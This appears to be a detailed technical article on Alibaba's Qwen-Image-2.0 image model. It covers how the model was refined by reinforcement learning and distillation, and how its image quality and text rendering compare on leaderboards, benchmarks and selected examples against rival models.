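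Leaving guidance out of the update also saves computation, because the program doesn't have to train the prediction without a prompt. The drawback is that the pictures are made with guidance, while the prediction trained on them is unguided. In the team's examples, combining guided generation with an unguided update worked best. Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with no guidance at all and raised its GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98, but GenEval wouldn't detect a loss of artistic styles or famous faces.

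#### Merging the two models and measuring the gain

Reinforcement learning for generation can make editing worse, and vice versa. The team therefore trained one model for each task and used both as teachers for a third, the student. The student starts from the base model and makes a picture in its usual way. At every step, training reduces the squared difference between the student's predicted velocity and that of the teacher for the task. The student thus learns how to continue after its own mistakes. It also learns to reproduce the teachers' guided predictions in a single pass. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the merged model draws sharper details and preserves faces better than a model trained on both tasks at once.

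The only evidence in the May technical report that reinforcement learning helped is a selection of before-and-after images. Xu and colleagues published scores a month later. On Qwen-Image-Bench, where an automatic judge trained on artists' ratings scores images from 0 to 100, the model's score rose from 55.2 to 57.8 after reinforcement learning. Creative generation gained the most, at 6.7 points. Beauty rose by only 1.6 points, although it had its own reward.

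In blind votes, the model gained 78 Elo points for generation and 93 for editing. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer the new version to the old one in about 61% of generation comparisons and 63% of editing comparisons. These figures are better evidence than the selected pictures, because both versions come from the same base model. They don't show how much each part of the procedure contributed.

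### From 80 network passes to four

To make the model faster, the team used distillation, which trains a fast student model to produce the same kind of pictures as a slow teacher model. The team used distribution matching distillation (DMD), a method from *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023). DMD requires the student's pictures to resemble the teacher's only as a group, so the two models can turn the same noise pattern into different pictures.

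The student makes a picture x_θ for a condition c, which is the prompt and any source image. The program adds noise to it and then changes the student's weights θ according to the gradient

∇_θ ℓ = E[(s_fake(x_t, t, c) − s_real(x_t, t, c)) ∇_θ x_θ], where x_t = (1 − t)x_θ + tξ

E is the average over many prompts, noise patterns and values of t. Each s is a score, the direction in which a noisy picture would become more probable. The teacher supplies s_real, which points towards the kind of picture the teacher makes. An extra network supplies s_fake, which points towards the kind the student makes now. The last factor, ∇_θ x_θ, converts a desired change to the picture into changes to the student's weights. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the student's pictures become more like the teacher's and less like its own current ones.

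An example with single numbers instead of pictures shows why both scores are necessary. Suppose the teacher's numbers follow a bell curve around 3, the student's follow one around 1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. At a value x, s_real is 3 − x and s_fake is 1 − x. The difference is 2 at every x, so the student's numbers all increase by the same amount and stay equally spread out. When the two curves coincide, the difference is zero and the numbers stop changing. With s_real alone, every number would move towards 3, and the student would end up producing only 3. Yin and colleagues observed this collapse in a similar toy experiment.

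The added noise makes the comparison possible by blurring the student's and teacher's pictures until the two groups overlap. Without it, the student's early pictures may be so unlike the teacher's that the teacher's score gives no reliable direction.

Both scores can be calculated from the velocities that flow-matching networks already predict: s_fake − s_real equals (1 − t)/t × (the teacher's velocity − the extra network's velocity). The extra network has to keep learning from the student's new pictures because the student keeps changing. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024), which extended the method to students with several steps, uses five updates of the extra network for each update of the student. The Qwen team doesn't say how many it uses.

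*Decoupled DMD* (2025), by researchers at Alibaba and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, points out that the teacher's score usually includes guidance. This adds a term to the training formula, (w − 1) times the difference between the teacher's scores with and without the prompt, where w is the guidance scale. In the paper's experiments, this term was the main reason the student could generate images in fewer steps. On its own, it eventually caused garish colours and noise, which the comparison of s_real and s_fake prevented. This training also builds guidance into the student, so the student needs only one pass per step.

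The technical report compares 40 steps with four "function evaluations", or passes through the network. This understates the saving. With guidance, the 40 steps take 80 passes, so the four-pass version needs about a twentieth of the computation for denoising. The total time falls by less because the condition encoder, the VAE decoder and the optional prompt enhancer still have to run. If 80 passes took 20 seconds and everything else took one second, the time per picture would drop from 21 seconds to two. The report gives no timings.

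Distilled models may also produce less varied pictures. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* that a student can do well under DMD by concentrating on the teacher's most common kinds of picture. To counter this, they train the student's first step, which settles the layout, to follow the teacher directly. The Qwen team cites this work but doesn't report how varied its own student's pictures are.

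### The teacher of the four-step model

The technical report identifies the teacher as Qwen-Image-2.0-Base, the model before reinforcement learning, in the text, but as Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, the model after it, in the caption to pictures comparing that model with the student. The pictures are again a selection, and the caption mentions portraits, landscapes and natural scenes but not images containing text. They show that four passes can produce attractive images, but not how often the quality drops or how small text is affected.

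A month later, the team reported in *Qwen-Image-Flash* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that a student taught only by the RL model improved at first, then began to produce distorted shapes. They suspect that the RL model's pictures are harder for a four-step network to imitate. They solved the problem by using the base model as the teacher for the first three steps and an equal mixture of both teachers for the last.

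They tested the result on 1,800 prompts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5 as judges. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Passes | All prompts (Gemini / GPT) | Text-heavy prompts (Gemini / GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80 | 3.41 / 4.09 | 3.08 / 3.73 |
| RL | 80 | 3.74 / 4.26 | 3.41 / 3.88 |
| Four-step student | 4 | 3.56 / 4.15 | 3.00 / 3.75 |

Overall, the student scored higher than the base model and lower than the RL model. On text-heavy prompts it scored about the same as the base model, so it kept little of the gain from reinforcement learning there. These scores are for the improved student from June. The team published none for the student in the May report.

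More training on text didn't help. In a separate experiment with the base model as teacher, the team trained one student on 20,000 text-heavy prompts and another on 20,000 portrait prompts. On text-heavy test prompts, Gemini gave the first student 1.97 and the second 3.12, and GPT also preferred the second. A student trained on a mixture of landscapes, portraits and text did almost as badly as the one trained on text alone. The paper doesn't establish why. The portrait student wasn't trained on text during distillation, so its ability to draw text must have come from earlier training. Distilling on text-heavy prompts seems to have damaged that ability.

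## Rankings by voters and by professional judges

Alibaba's first evidence for the overall quality of Qwen-Image-2.0 was its ranking on AI Arena, a blind comparison site that Alibaba runs. In February 2026 the model scored 1029 for text-to-image generation and 1034 for editing a single image, according to Aigazine. These scores come from separate leaderboards, so the higher editing score doesn't mean that the model edits better than it generates. It ranked third in generation, behind Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and second in editing, behind Nano Banana Pro and ahead of ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Some other accounts swap the two scores or wrongly rank the model first.

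The Decoder pointed out that the model had far fewer votes than its main rivals, which makes its score less certain. For models of similar strength, the 95% margin of error after n votes is roughly 680/√n points, or about 22 points after 1,000 votes and 7 after 10,000.

Blind voting prevents voters from favouring a familiar brand, but whoever runs the site still makes other decisions. For the 2025 comparison on AI Arena, the Qwen team wrote the prompts and invited the evaluators. A developer in that position may choose prompts that suit its own model, even without meaning to.

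### LMArena, from April 2026

LMArena is independent of Alibaba, and its users write their own prompts. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* reports that the model scored 1168 there on 22 April, ranking ninth overall and first among Chinese models. The report calls the entry "Qwen-Image-2.0", but LMArena announced it a day later as the April version of Pro. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the cheaper standard model performs.

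By the Elo formula, Pro should have won these shares of its comparisons with the leaders and with its predecessor:

| Rival | Rival's score | Comparisons won by Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 1512 | 12% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1270 | 36% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1244 | 39% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1235 | 40% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 1136 | 55% |

The first two scores come from LMArena's *Arena Trends*, and the others from CodeSOTA's *Arena · Text-to-Image*, a copy of the leaderboard that doesn't yet include GPT Image 2. The percentages are approximate because the scores date from slightly different times.

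On these figures, Pro was a modest improvement over Qwen-Image-2512, which voters would still have preferred in 45 of 100 comparisons. The technical report describes the improvement over earlier Qwen models as substantial.

The gap between Pro and GPT Image 2 was probably smaller than it first looked. GPT Image 2 had only just entered the leaderboard when it had 1512 points. By 25 May, its medium-quality setting had 1388 points from 40,350 votes, according to DataLearner's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜* (2026). Nano Banana 2 had 1271 points, almost the same as in April, so the scale as a whole had not shifted. Pro would win 22% of comparisons against a model with 1388 points, up from 12% against one with 1512.

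Pro's score rose over the following months, but its rank fell. When its successor, Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, entered in fifth place that summer with 1263 points, Pro was 15th and 72 points behind, according to LMArena's *More exciting news from @Alibaba_Qwen*. Pro's score was therefore 1191, up 23 points since April. Other developers were also improving quickly. On 10 August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain of 79 points over the company's previous model, more than twice Pro's lead over Qwen-Image-2512.

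### The comparison in the Wan-Image report

Alibaba has a second team that builds image models, called Wan. Its report *Wan-Image* (2026), dated 27 April, presents a human evaluation with a measure that differs from Elo:

Win Score = (wins + 0.5 × comparisons where both pictures are good) / all comparisons

If Wan-Image wins 45 of 100 comparisons and loses 25, and evaluators call both pictures good in 20 and both bad in 10, its Win Score is 55% and its rival's is 35%. The scores add up to less than 100% because neither model gets credit when both pictures are bad.

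The Wan team reports that its model beat Seedream 5.0 Lite and GPT Image 1.5 overall but trailed Nano Banana Pro. In the text, the team mentions Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro only as one of the models in side-by-side pictures, so the text doesn't show which of Alibaba's two models people prefer.

On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, an independent ranking in which anyone can vote, Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro had 1029 points in late September 2026 and Wan 2.7 Pro, the top version of the Wan model, had 983. Voters should therefore prefer the Qwen model in about 57% of comparisons. The leaderboard contradicts the Wan team's own results, since it ranks both GPT Image 1.5 (1105 points) and Seedream 5.0 Lite (1009) above Wan 2.7 Pro. GPT Image 1.5 should win about two thirds of its comparisons with Wan 2.7 Pro. Different prompts, evaluators or settings could explain the disagreement without bad faith,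 but it is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own evaluation alone.

### Qwen-Image-Bench

In May, Alibaba published a benchmark that scores pictures in much more detail than a vote can. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that older tests no longer distinguish the best models from one another and neglect much of what professional artists need.

The two Qwen models from 2025 show that scores on older tests don't always match people's preferences. *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.87 for the original Qwen-Image on the object test GenEval and 0.75 for the newer Qwen-Image-2512. Yet Alibaba's experts and the voters on Artificial Analysis both clearly preferred the newer model.

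#### Prompts and facets

The benchmark has 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in Chinese and English. Two language models, Qwen3-Max and ChatGPT-5.2, drafted the prompts. Professional artists then rewrote weak prompts and discarded those that were trivial or ambiguous. The prompts cover 17 kinds of professional work, and most test several abilities at once.

Li and colleagues divide image generation into five broad areas: quality, aesthetics, alignment (how well the picture matches the prompt), real-world fidelity and creative generation. These contain 23 abilities, which in turn contain 56 facets, such as anatomy, colour harmony and product design. Each facet gets one of three marks, or none if it doesn't apply to the picture:

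| Mark | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A clear defect | 0 |
| 1 | No visible defect | 60 |
| 2 | Exceptionally good | 100 |

The program averages the facet scores within each ability, then the abilities within each area, and finally the areas. For example, an area might have two relevant abilities, one with facets scoring 100 and 60 and the other with a single facet scoring 0. The abilities average 80 and 0, so the area gets 40 points, while a plain average of the three facets would be 53. One defect can therefore lower the score a lot when few facets apply.

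A picture with no defects but nothing exceptional gets 60 points. Pro's average with Chinese prompts was 57.8, so its exceptional facets didn't quite make up for its defects.

#### The annotators and the judge model

The team trained a judge model, Q-Judger, so that people would not have to mark every picture. They started with Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that also accepts images, and trained it further on more than 130,000 marked pictures. Eighty annotators with art-school degrees and backgrounds in photography, directing or fine art did the marking. At least three of them marked each picture, without knowing which model had made it.

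To check Q-Judger, the team asked senior experts to rate pictures from 18 image models in each of the five areas, on a scale from 1 to 10. It then compared the experts' ranking of the models with the judge's, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two places. For instance, Qwen-Image-2512 came eighth with the experts and 12th with the judge, so d is 4 and d² is 16. With Chinese prompts, the 18 models' values of d² add up to 74, which gives a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With English prompts, the correlation was 0.90.

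A high correlation means that the judge ranks models much as the experts do. It doesn't show how often the judge is right about a single picture, because random mistakes largely cancel out over 1,000 prompts.

#### Fifth place for Pro

The experts put Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro fifth of the 18 models, and so did the judge in both languages:

| Model | Experts (1–10) | Judge, Chinese prompts (0–100) | Judge, English prompts (0–100) |
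|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 9.10 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | 8.71 | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 8.63 | 59.5 | 59.3 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 7.43 | 59.7 | 60.4 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 6.99 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen Image 2512 | 5.45 | 52.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen Image | 2.70 | 49.2 | 48.5 |

The experts saw much larger differences between some models than the judge did. They rated Nano Banana Pro 1.2 points above GPT Image 1.5, while the judge put GPT Image 1.5 slightly ahead. The experts also gave Pro a clear lead over ByteDance's sixth-placed Seedream 5.0, which they scored at 6.44. The judge gave Pro a lead of only 0.6 points in Chinese and 0.1 in English.

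The experts ranked the top six models in the same order in all five areas. Either each model really was better than the next in every area, or the experts let their general impression of a picture influence every rating. The judge scores separate aspects, and its rankings vary more between areas. With Chinese prompts, it placed Pro fifth for alignment, seventh for aesthetics and sixth in the other three areas.

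Pro did especially well on storyboards and comics, where it beat the average of the three models ranked just above it by 10 and 5 points respectively. Its weaknesses compared with those models included anatomy, game design and depicting objects accurately. All the models did poorly on anatomy, where the highest score was 20.9 out of 100.

#### Alibaba as examiner and candidate

Largely the same people made the benchmark and Qwen-Image-2.0. Chenfei Wu, the benchmark's corresponding author, is also a core contributor to the model. Alibaba wrote the scoring rules and built the judge from its own language model.

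OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came first in every area, three other American models also beat Pro, and the experts ranked the original Qwen-Image second to last, so the results don't look like simple self-promotion. The annotators also worked blind, but that doesn't correct for the choice of prompts and facets. For example, a benchmark with more comics and fewer pictures of people would favour Pro.

A second risk is that developers improve a model's score faster than the model itself. Li and colleagues recommend the benchmark as a guide for developing image models, and the Qwen team later used it to measure the effect of its reinforcement learning. A team that keeps the versions that score well also tends to keep those that benefit from the judge's mistakes. Alibaba has published the prompts and the judge, which lets competitors select versions the same way but also lets outsiders repeat the test.

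### Later models on the same benchmark

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues added LLaDA-Image, an open-weights model from Inclusion AI. It scored 53.5 with English prompts and 53.4 with Chinese ones, ahead of every other open model in their tables but about 4 points behind Pro. Their tables again show Pro in fifth place, but they copied Alibaba's scores for Pro and the other closed models, so this doesn't confirm the original result.

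Tencent's WeChat team reported its own set of scores in *WeLM-Image* (2026). It left out Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro but included the successor, Qwen-Image-3.0, which came second:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 61.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 59.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 59.6 |
| WeLM-Image-Turbo | 56.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 49.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 46.3 |

Tencent has no reason to favor an Alibaba model, so Qwen-Image-3.0's high ranking is better evidence than a similar result from Alibaba would be. But scores vary between teams. Both 2025 Qwen models score 2 to 3 points lower in Tencent's results than in Alibaba's, while Nano Banana Pro scores slightly higher. Pro's narrow lead over Seedream 5.0 in the judge's ranking is much smaller than these differences, so it could easily disappear in another test.

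Prompt enhancers also affect the scores. In Tencent's test, the score of Baidu's ERNIE-Image-Turbo rose from 53.3 to 55.3 when an enhancer rewrote the prompts first. That gain is larger than the gap between Pro and Nano Banana Pro in Alibaba's Chinese results.

### The standard model and Pro

Artificial Analysis lists both versions of Qwen-Image-2.0, which makes it possible to compare them directly. According to an early description of the site, *Image Generators in the Arena*, people who have voted at least 30 times can also see a leaderboard based on their own choices. These were the public results in late September 2026, with the price of 1,000 images from each developer:

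| Place | Model | Score | Margin | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 | ±9 | $211 |
| 3 | GPT Image 2 | 1171 | ±9 | $211 |
| 20 | Qwen Image 2.0 Pro (22 April) | 1029 | ±9 | $75 |
| 42 | Qwen Image Max 2512 | 998 | ±10 | $20 |
| 71 | Qwen Image 2.0 (3 March) | 961 | ±8 | $35 |
| 105 | Qwen Image | 888 | ±7 | $20 |

Pro's score here matches the launch model's February score on AI Arena only by coincidence. Artificial Analysis uses its own scale, on which FLUX.2 [dev] always has 1000 points.

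Pro leads the standard model by 68 points, so voters can be expected to prefer it in about 60% of comparisons. The standard model, a smaller network that can both generate and edit images, is 37 points behind the older Qwen Image Max 2512 in generation. That gap is larger than the margins of error can explain, and it means voters would prefer the older model in about 55% of comparisons.

The Artificial Analysis result is much weaker than third place on AI Arena. More than 20 of the models ahead of standard Qwen-Image-2.0 on Artificial Analysis were already available in February. AI Arena may have included fewer of them, and its prompts and voters were different. Artificial Analysis also tested a version from March, which may differ from the one on AI Arena.

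Alibaba hasn't explained in detail how it turned the standard model into Pro. Reinforcement learning may account for much of the difference between the two. Xu and colleagues found that it raised the base model's Elo score for generation by 78 points, close to the 68-point gap between standard and Pro. Their trained model also scored 57.8 on Qwen-Image-Bench, the same as Pro. The similar scores suggest, but don't prove, that the trained model and Pro are the same.

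Pro placed 20th partly because of its age. Of the 19 models ahead of it, only GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro had come out by the end of April, so Pro ranked fifth among models released by then. It also came fifth on Qwen-Image-Bench, behind the same four models. By September, though, it was no longer good value for overall quality, since 11 of the models ahead of it cost less.

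### Where voters and experts disagree

Seventeen of the 18 models in Alibaba's expert ratings have a clear counterpart on Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by public vote. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.88, almost as high as the correlation between the experts and Alibaba's own judge. This agreement is the best evidence that the expert ratings are broadly sound, because Alibaba doesn't control the public votes.

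The experts and the public agree less about the middle of the field. The experts gave Pro 6.99 points, Seedream 4.0 4.80 and FLUX.2 Max 4.49. On Artificial Analysis, the three models are practically tied, with 1029, 1028 and 1021 points. Qwen-Image-2512 also ranks higher with the experts than with the public. Bias in the benchmark may explain some of this, but the original Qwen-Image did badly with both groups, so the experts didn't simply favour Alibaba's models.

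Voters and experts also had different tasks. A voter chooses between two pictures, and an attractive face or dramatic lighting can outweigh the absence of an object the prompt asked for. The experts rated alignment and real-world fidelity separately from beauty, which gives mistakes more weight. Half of their prompts were long, which gives a model that follows detailed instructions well more opportunity to stand out. The public vote is probably the better guide for someone who wants an attractive picture from a short request, while the expert ratings are more relevant to a designer with a detailed brief, as long as it resembles the prompts Alibaba chose.

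## Tests of text rendering and editing

Rankings of whole pictures can't settle Alibaba's main claim, that Qwen-Image-2.0 draws even long text with hardly any mistakes. A test of text rendering has to check the spelling and whether the text is in the right place, in the right order and large enough to read. If the model writes the wording, someone has to check the facts too.

### The Orchid Pavilion Preface

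Alibaba's hardest public example is the *Orchid Pavilion Preface*, the calligrapher Wang Xizhi's 324-character account of a spring gathering. The picture shown at the launch contained the whole text, and the team said that a handful of characters were wrong. If a handful means five, the model drew 98.5% of the characters correctly. That is impressive for an image model, but the picture would need correcting before it could be printed as calligraphy.

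At this length, small differences in accuracy per character matter a lot. If p is the chance of drawing one character correctly, the chance of a perfect page is p³²⁴:

| Accuracy per character | Average number of wrong characters | Chance of a perfect page |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 99.5% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 72% |

At 99% accuracy, a user would need about 26 attempts on average to get one perfect page. Generating the images would cost little, but someone would have to proofread more than 8,000 characters to find the perfect page.

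The formula assumes that errors are independent and that all characters are equally hard, but neither assumption is quite true. The character 之 occurs 20 times in the Preface, and a model that has learned it well will get all 20 right. Every page will contain an error if the model has never learned 稽, the rare character that Qwen-Image-Edit had trouble rendering in 2025. Errors can also cluster on some pages. If a third of the pages have ten wrong characters each and the rest have none, the average accuracy is still about 99%, but two thirds of the pages are perfect. Only error counts from many attempts could show which pattern fits Qwen-Image-2.0.

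The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* compares six models on the Preface. The prompt contains the complete text and asks for Wang Xizhi's small regular script, in columns from right to left, on an ink painting of a scholar with a zither. The models therefore only had to copy and arrange the text. The team lists these faults in the five rivals' pictures:

| Model | Spelling | Layout |
|---|---|---|
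| GPT Image 2 | Frequent wrong characters | Characters much too small |
| Nano Banana Pro | Several wrong characters | Text incomplete, some passages repeated |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | Frequent wrong characters | Characters too small to read easily |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Many wrong characters | Characters of uneven size |
| Wan2.7 Pro | Unrelated content instead of the requested text | – |

According to the team, only Qwen-Image-2.0 managed the task, with "negligible errors". The team doesn't count the errors in any of the pictures, so "negligible" could mean none or the same handful as in February. In 2025 the team published accuracy scores for single characters and long passages, but the new report has no such score for Qwen-Image-2.0.

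The choice of text may also have helped. The Preface is one of the most copied works of Chinese calligraphy, so the training data probably contains many versions of it. The Qwen team has used it as a demonstration since August 2025 and feeds the model's failures back into training. An obscure passage of the same length would be a better test of how the model handles a customer's own text.

### Many short texts in one picture

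A second comparison tests whether each text ends up in the right place. The prompt describes two shops on a winter street in Beijing, with twelve separate pieces of text on objects including carved and flower-covered shop signs, three scrolls on a wall inside, a neon sign, a snowman's chalkboard, a balloon and the back of a passing rider's jacket. Most are a few characters long, so spelling each one is much easier than copying the Preface. The difficulty is keeping them separate and putting each on the right object.

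GPT Image 2 drew the main signs correctly, but the vertical posters and small details were mostly gibberish. Nano Banana Pro, Seedream 5.0 Lite and Qwen-Image-2512 also failed on posters or banners at the sides. Wan2.7 Pro misplaced the rider's slogan, putting it at the bottom right of the picture like a subtitle. A program that only compared the characters in the picture with those in the prompt would count the slogan as correct. The team reports that Qwen-Image-2.0 got both the characters and their positions right.

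In other examples, the team criticises other models' images for their appearance as well as their text. One prompt describes an elderly couple in a pub, with a sign in the window behind them. The man's head should hide the last letter of "SERVED". Qwen-Image-2512 and Wan2.7 Pro rendered the description literally as "SERVE(D)", while Seedream 5.0 Lite left out "DAILY" and turned "12-8PM" into "12-8M". The team reports no spelling mistakes in GPT Image 2's picture but says the stone wall is too smooth. For a second scene, on a railway platform, it mentions no fault in GPT Image 2's picture.

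The developer chose all of these examples, and it could have found such examples even if its model were no better than the others. If six equally good models each succeeded on half of all prompts, independently of one another, each would be the only one to succeed on about one prompt in 64. A team that tried 1,000 prompts would find about 16 where only its own model succeeded, and every rival could find about as many. Measuring an error rate would require a fixed set of prompts and a count of the failures.

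### Text scores on Qwen-Image-Bench

Qwen-Image-Bench, Alibaba's test of professional image generation, at least uses the same prompts for every model and scores text separately. It divides text rendering into accuracy, layout, font and the use of several languages. Li and colleagues found larger differences between models on text accuracy than on any other of the 56 facets. These are scores for Chinese prompts, from 0 to 100:

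| Model | Text accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 | 80.7 |
| GPT Image 2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 73.4 |
| Average of Nano Banana 2, Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5 | about 62 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 65.2 |
| GLM-Image | 56.8 |
| GPT Image 1 | 50.1 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 26.2 |
| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | 16.6 |

Pro beat the average of the three models by 11 points here and by 3 points on font, although all three rank above it on the benchmark as a whole. But Seedream 5.0 and GPT Image 2 both scored higher than Pro on Chinese text, even though Pro's own developer made the test. GLM-Image, which came last overall, did better on text than several models that made more attractive pictures.

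Each picture receives 0, 60 or 100 points, so the scores are averages of these marks, not percentages of correct characters. Pro's score of 73.4 could mean that no picture failed and a third were exceptional, or that 27% failed and the rest were exceptional. Such a score therefore can't confirm a claim of near-perfect text.

Pro did less well on infographics. Alibaba promised "professional infographics" when it launched the model, but Pro scored only 58.3 on the benchmark's information visualisation facet. GPT Image 2 scored 86.5, Nano Banana 2 72.0 and Seedream 5.0 67.8, and the two other models ranked above Pro overall scored about 61 each. Judging by this benchmark, Pro is better at rendering text than at organising information into the coherent charts, arrows and groupings that an infographic also needs.

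Li and colleagues describe Pro's text accuracy inconsistently, listing it among the model's weak points in one passage and presenting it as Pro's largest lead over the three models ranked above it in another. The scores support the second description. With English prompts, Pro also rose from fourth to second place for graphic design, so its strengths aren't limited to Chinese.

### Labels in scientific illustrations

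Researchers outside Alibaba tested Pro on a harder kind of text in June 2026. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) uses 1,300 illustrations from Nature Portfolio journals, covering materials science, earth science and life science. Experts with doctorates wrote a prompt for each illustration, and a language model produced a second, more structured version with the same content. Nine image models generated figures from the prompts. The researchers didn't select the best attempts or tune the prompts for any model.

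The researchers break each original figure down into small elements, such as a label, an object or an arrow from one object to another. An element is required if the prompt mentions it and optional if it appears only in the original figure. Each required label gets a score of

exact × (0.5 × readable + 0.5 × attached)

Each term is 1 or 0. "Exact" means the wording matches, and "attached" means the label belongs to the right object or region. A misspelled label therefore scores 0, and a correct, legible label on the wrong part scores 0.5. Text faithfulness is the average score over all required labels. Text precision is the share of text elements in the picture that match something in the prompt or the original figure, so it falls when a model adds unsupported text.

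Suppose the prompt for a drawing of a cell requires ten labels, and the model draws three correctly, puts a fourth on the wrong part, and omits or misspells the other six. Its text faithfulness is 3.5/10, or 0.35. If the picture contains eight pieces of text and five of them have a match, its text precision is 5/8, or 0.63.

The table also gives the score for layout, which depends on the number and arrangement of the panels:

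| Model | Text faithfulness | Text precision | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0.389 | 0.479 | 0.886 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.362 | 0.485 | 0.685 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.361 | 0.438 | 0.710 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.333 | 0.507 | 0.870 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.289 | 0.320 | 0.686 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 0.234 | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.179 | 0.298 | 0.562 |
| Ovis-Image | 0.101 | 0.230 | 0.584 |
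| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 0.087 | 0.295 | 0.655 |

Pro came sixth for text faithfulness, behind the open-weights model FLUX.2 [dev], and seventh for layout. Its text faithfulness score was 0.234. Since a label can earn half a point or a full point, Pro earned credit for between 23% and 47% of the required labels. This is far from near-perfect text, though no model did well.

Yet Pro had the highest text precision of all nine models, probably partly because it wrote less. A picture with a single correct label has a precision of 1, even if nine others are missing. Pro's two scores are consistent with a model that tends to leave labels out rather than invent them. Scientists can spot a missing label more easily than an invented one, though either makes the figure unusable. About 44% of Pro's text still had no support in the prompt or the original.

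A third measure comes closer to testing the models' knowledge. It uses the same scoring rule but covers only labels in the original figure that are missing from the prompt. Pro scored 0.054 and GPT Image 2 scored 0.141, so users can't rely on either to supply missing labels. None of the measures directly tests whether the text is true. A label can be scientifically correct without appearing in the original figure, and a correctly spelled "nucleus" on the wrong part of a cell is a factual error that this test counts as an attachment problem.

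On Qwen-Image-Bench, by contrast, Pro scored 73 for Chinese text accuracy and FLUX.2 Max scored 26, while here a sibling of FLUX.2 Max beat Pro. Language may explain part of the difference, because the journals publish in English. Scientific figures also have many small technical labels, and a model has to attach each one to a particular object. Users who want Chinese posters and those who want English diagrams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

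### Alibaba's editing comparisons

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* again relies on selected pictures to evaluate editing. It compares Qwen-Image-2.0 with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, Wan2.7 Pro, Seedream 5.0 Lite and Nano Banana Pro, but not with GPT Image 2, which it included in the comparisons for generation.

Two examples imitate the Chinese tradition of writing a poem on a painting. In the first, the models had to add Li Bai's poem about the waterfall at Mount Lu to a landscape. Seedream got one of the poem's 28 characters wrong, and Wan wrote the whole poem twice. Nano Banana Pro and Edit-2511 made the text too small for the landscape. Qwen-Image-2.0 placed the poem in the sky, in vertical columns from right to left, and made no mistakes.

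The second poem has 40 characters, several of them rare. Nano Banana Pro changed the order of the couplets, and Seedream split the poem into separate columns that can't be read in the right order. Edit-2511's text was barely legible. Most of these are layout errors, which a model can make even when it draws every character correctly. Qwen-Image-2.0 again got everything right, according to the team.

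These poems are much easier to reproduce correctly than the Preface. With 99% accuracy per character and independent errors, a model gets all of 28 characters right about 75% of the time and all of 40 characters right about 67% of the time, so one perfect copy of each poem is weak evidence about longer texts. The placement is more impressive, because the instruction for the first poem was only to add it to the image.

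The other two examples test whether the models preserve a subject's identity. In one, the models must place a carrot and a tissue in front of a cat, with the carrot on the left, and put a hat from a second picture on the cat's head. The cat's expression and posture should stay the same. Edit-2511 changed the colour and pattern of the fur, Wan changed the posture, and Seedream put the objects behind the cat. The team's only complaint about Nano Banana Pro is that the added objects looked unrealistic.

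In the last example, a Colombian painter sits outdoors in Switzerland and paints the person from the user's photo. Edit-2511 left out the person, and Wan and Nano Banana Pro changed the person's appearance. Qwen-Image-2.0 kept the face, the sunglasses and the pattern of the cardigan. This edit replaces nearly the whole scene, so the model can't succeed by copying most of the original pixels. The team again doesn't report how many attempts it made or how often the model failed.

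### Measured results for text edits

A benchmark from Tencent and several universities measures edits to text, though it doesn't include Qwen-Image-2.0. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Evolution*, tested the editor that came before it, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, and its successor Qwen-Image-3.0. For each task, a checklist sets out what should change and what should stay the same, and a vision-language model scores every item. The score for a text-heavy edit is

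0.75 × score for the text + 0.25 × score for the rest of the image

On a scale from 0 to 5, Edit-2511 scored 3.43 and Qwen-Image-3.0 scored 4.11. Seedream 5.0 Pro led with 4.29, and GPT Image 2 scored 4.13. From Edit-2511 to Qwen-Image-3.0, the score for making the requested text changes rose from 3.66 to 4.37, while the score for preserving the other text rose only from 3.58 to 3.73. The results don't show how much of this improvement was already present in Qwen-Image-2.0.

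He and colleagues also found that a high average score can hide many failures. On 280 tasks with requirements for both the text and the image, only 25% of GPT Image 2's pictures scored at least 4 points on every item. Each additional requirement is another opportunity to fail, and a perfect Preface is rare for a similar reason.

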